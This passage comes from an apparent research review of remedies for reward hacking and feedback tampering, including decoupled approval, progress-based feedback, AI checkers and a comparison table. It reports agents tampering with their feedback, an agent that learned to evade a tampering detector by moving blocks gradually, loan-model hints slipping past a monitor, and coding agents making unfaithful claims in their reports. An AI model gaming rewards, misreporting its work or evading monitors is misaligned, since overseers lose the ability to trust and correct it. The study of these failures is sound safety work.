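The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated the approval by passing each summary to a frozen model and scoring its decision, and the hidden hints about nationality returned. This requirement conflicts with a remedy for sycophancy proposed by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which people see the simulated consequences of advice before rating it. Seeing consequences helps a person judge a single answer, but it also rewards an agent for engineering consequences that look good.

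Approval must also be accurate enough to teach the task. In the grid world, agents with noisier approval had to look further ahead to succeed, which made hacking more likely, although agents in some settings still avoided it. Heath replaced the perfect approval with predictions learned from examples. His best agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original study, so it may not have learned enough to hack or to do the task well.

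### Asking about an action the agent doesn't take

MONA still lets an agent gain by corrupting the approval for its current step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied, and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. The paper's remedy is to separate the action the agent takes from the action the teacher judges.

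1. The agent uses its policy to draw two actions independently.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the teacher about the other.
3. Training changes the probability only of the action it asked about.

Suppose collecting an apple deserves an approval of 1, while pushing a block deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives next. In ordinary training, pushing appears to be worth 10 and collecting only 1. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and pushes the block half the time, it receives an average of 5 extra points whichever action it asks for feedback on. Collecting then scores 6 and pushing scores 5, so the agent learns to collect apples.

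The researchers tested this in a 3D game where the distance between two movable blocks carried the feedback to the agent.

| Source of the training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, short-sighted | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, short-sighted | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

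Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval, and the rest came from decoupling. The agents with a secure reward had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so their 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Results were similar with a second learning algorithm, where adding decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

Agents lost little performance, but the teacher has the difficult task of predicting the consequences of actions that the agent may never take. In the experiments, a trained network acted as the teacher over roughly 100 million steps. The proof also assumes that tampering changes the score for every possible question by the same amount. A compliment that makes a user rate everything more generously would roughly fit this assumption, but one that makes the user approve of compliments in particular would not. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that cases that break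 the assumption are common in the real world.

### Asking about progress instead of performance

Asking people a different question can also improve their feedback. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, showed people a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated its performance from 0 to 100 as it worked, and another group of 18 estimated how much of the task was complete. The table shows each group's average answer at the last step.

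| What the robot did | Progress | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Missed the stirrer but went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last case, people were rating the recent steps, which looked fine, although there was no longer any tea to make. An agent trained on those ratings could do well by performing the usual steps without accomplishing the task. The progress estimates showed that the task had failed. In a separate test, estimating progress took people no more time or effort than rating performance.

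Ideally, progress depends only on the current situation, so it could also serve as the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping method and prevent an agent from gaining extra reward by going in loops. Real estimates of progress are noisier than this ideal, and Yu and colleagues tested the feedback without training an agent on it. A robot hand that only appears to grasp an object would also appear to be making progress.

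### When an assistant checks the work

AI assistants could help people judge work that they can't check alone. Uesato and colleagues describe two proposals: amplification, in which the agent itself helps its supervisor, and debate, which structures the task to make the supervisor's job easier. More modest tools already work to some extent. Yang and colleagues' automated checker caught most of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, but those agents hadn't trained against the checker, and an agent trained against it can learn to get past it.

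Uesato and colleagues observed this with a network they had trained to detect tampering with the blocks. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. The researchers then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector flagged tampering. This agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. The loan model's hidden hints got past its monitor in much the same way.

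Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. A developer can reduce this selection by keeping the monitor out of the reward and using it only to decide whether to release an agent. But a developer who keeps retraining until an agent passes still selects for agents that the monitor can't catch.

A capable assistant can also mislead the teacher without making a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a teacher who asks traders in a prediction market how well each loan summary will turn out. Traders who spot the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score. The teacher would then reward the exploit by approving the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

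### The remedies compared

The results below come from very different tasks, so they don't show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Gap it closes | Best evidence | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging invented behaviour (ReQueST) | Reward model errors on unfamiliar behaviour | 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events with real teachers | 170 hours of human work and a learned simulator | Dangers the teacher can't recognise |
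| Ensembles and pessimism | Reward model errors that vary between models | Better policies than with single reward models | Several models; some good behaviour passed up | Errors that all members share |
| MONA | Multi-step plans to gain reward | Hacking fell from 91.5% to 0% in a grid world | Good strategies the teacher doesn't understand | Single-step exploits |
| Decoupled approval | Corrupted feedback | Tampering fell from 78% to 6% | Teacher must judge actions not taken | Tampering that favours particular actions |
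| Progress feedback | Praise for steps that don't achieve the goal | Failed task got 23.4 for progress, 91.0 for performance | No extra time or effort found | Misleading appearances; untested in training |
| AI checkers | Work the teacher can't check | Found 87% of unfaithful claims | Reliable records of the agent's actions | Agents that learn to evade the checker |
| A better view | Behaviour that looks alike to the teacher | White lines stopped the false grasping | Extra sensors, records or time | Differences that still don't show |
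| Continuing human feedback | Reward model errors on new behaviour | In Atari, hacking persisted only with frozen models | Labelling throughout training | The teacher's own mistakes |
| KL penalty | Exploits far from the starting policy | Chatbot scored 16.8, against 9.2 without it | Useful changes also penalised | Extreme reward errors |
| Occupancy penalty | Small changes that add up | Prevented hacking in all four tasks tested | Penalty strength is hard to choose | Little gain when the proxy is poor |
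| Reading praise as a message | Praise that rewards going in circles | Learners usually finished the task | Needs a model of how people teach | People who teach differently |
| Inverse reward design | Situations the designer forgot | Simulated robots entered lava less often | Unfamiliar opportunities avoided | Rewards that were wrong where tested |
| Permission to hack in training | Hacking that leads to wider misconduct | Less misconduct in Anthropic's study | Training still rewards the hack | Some bad behaviour still spreads |
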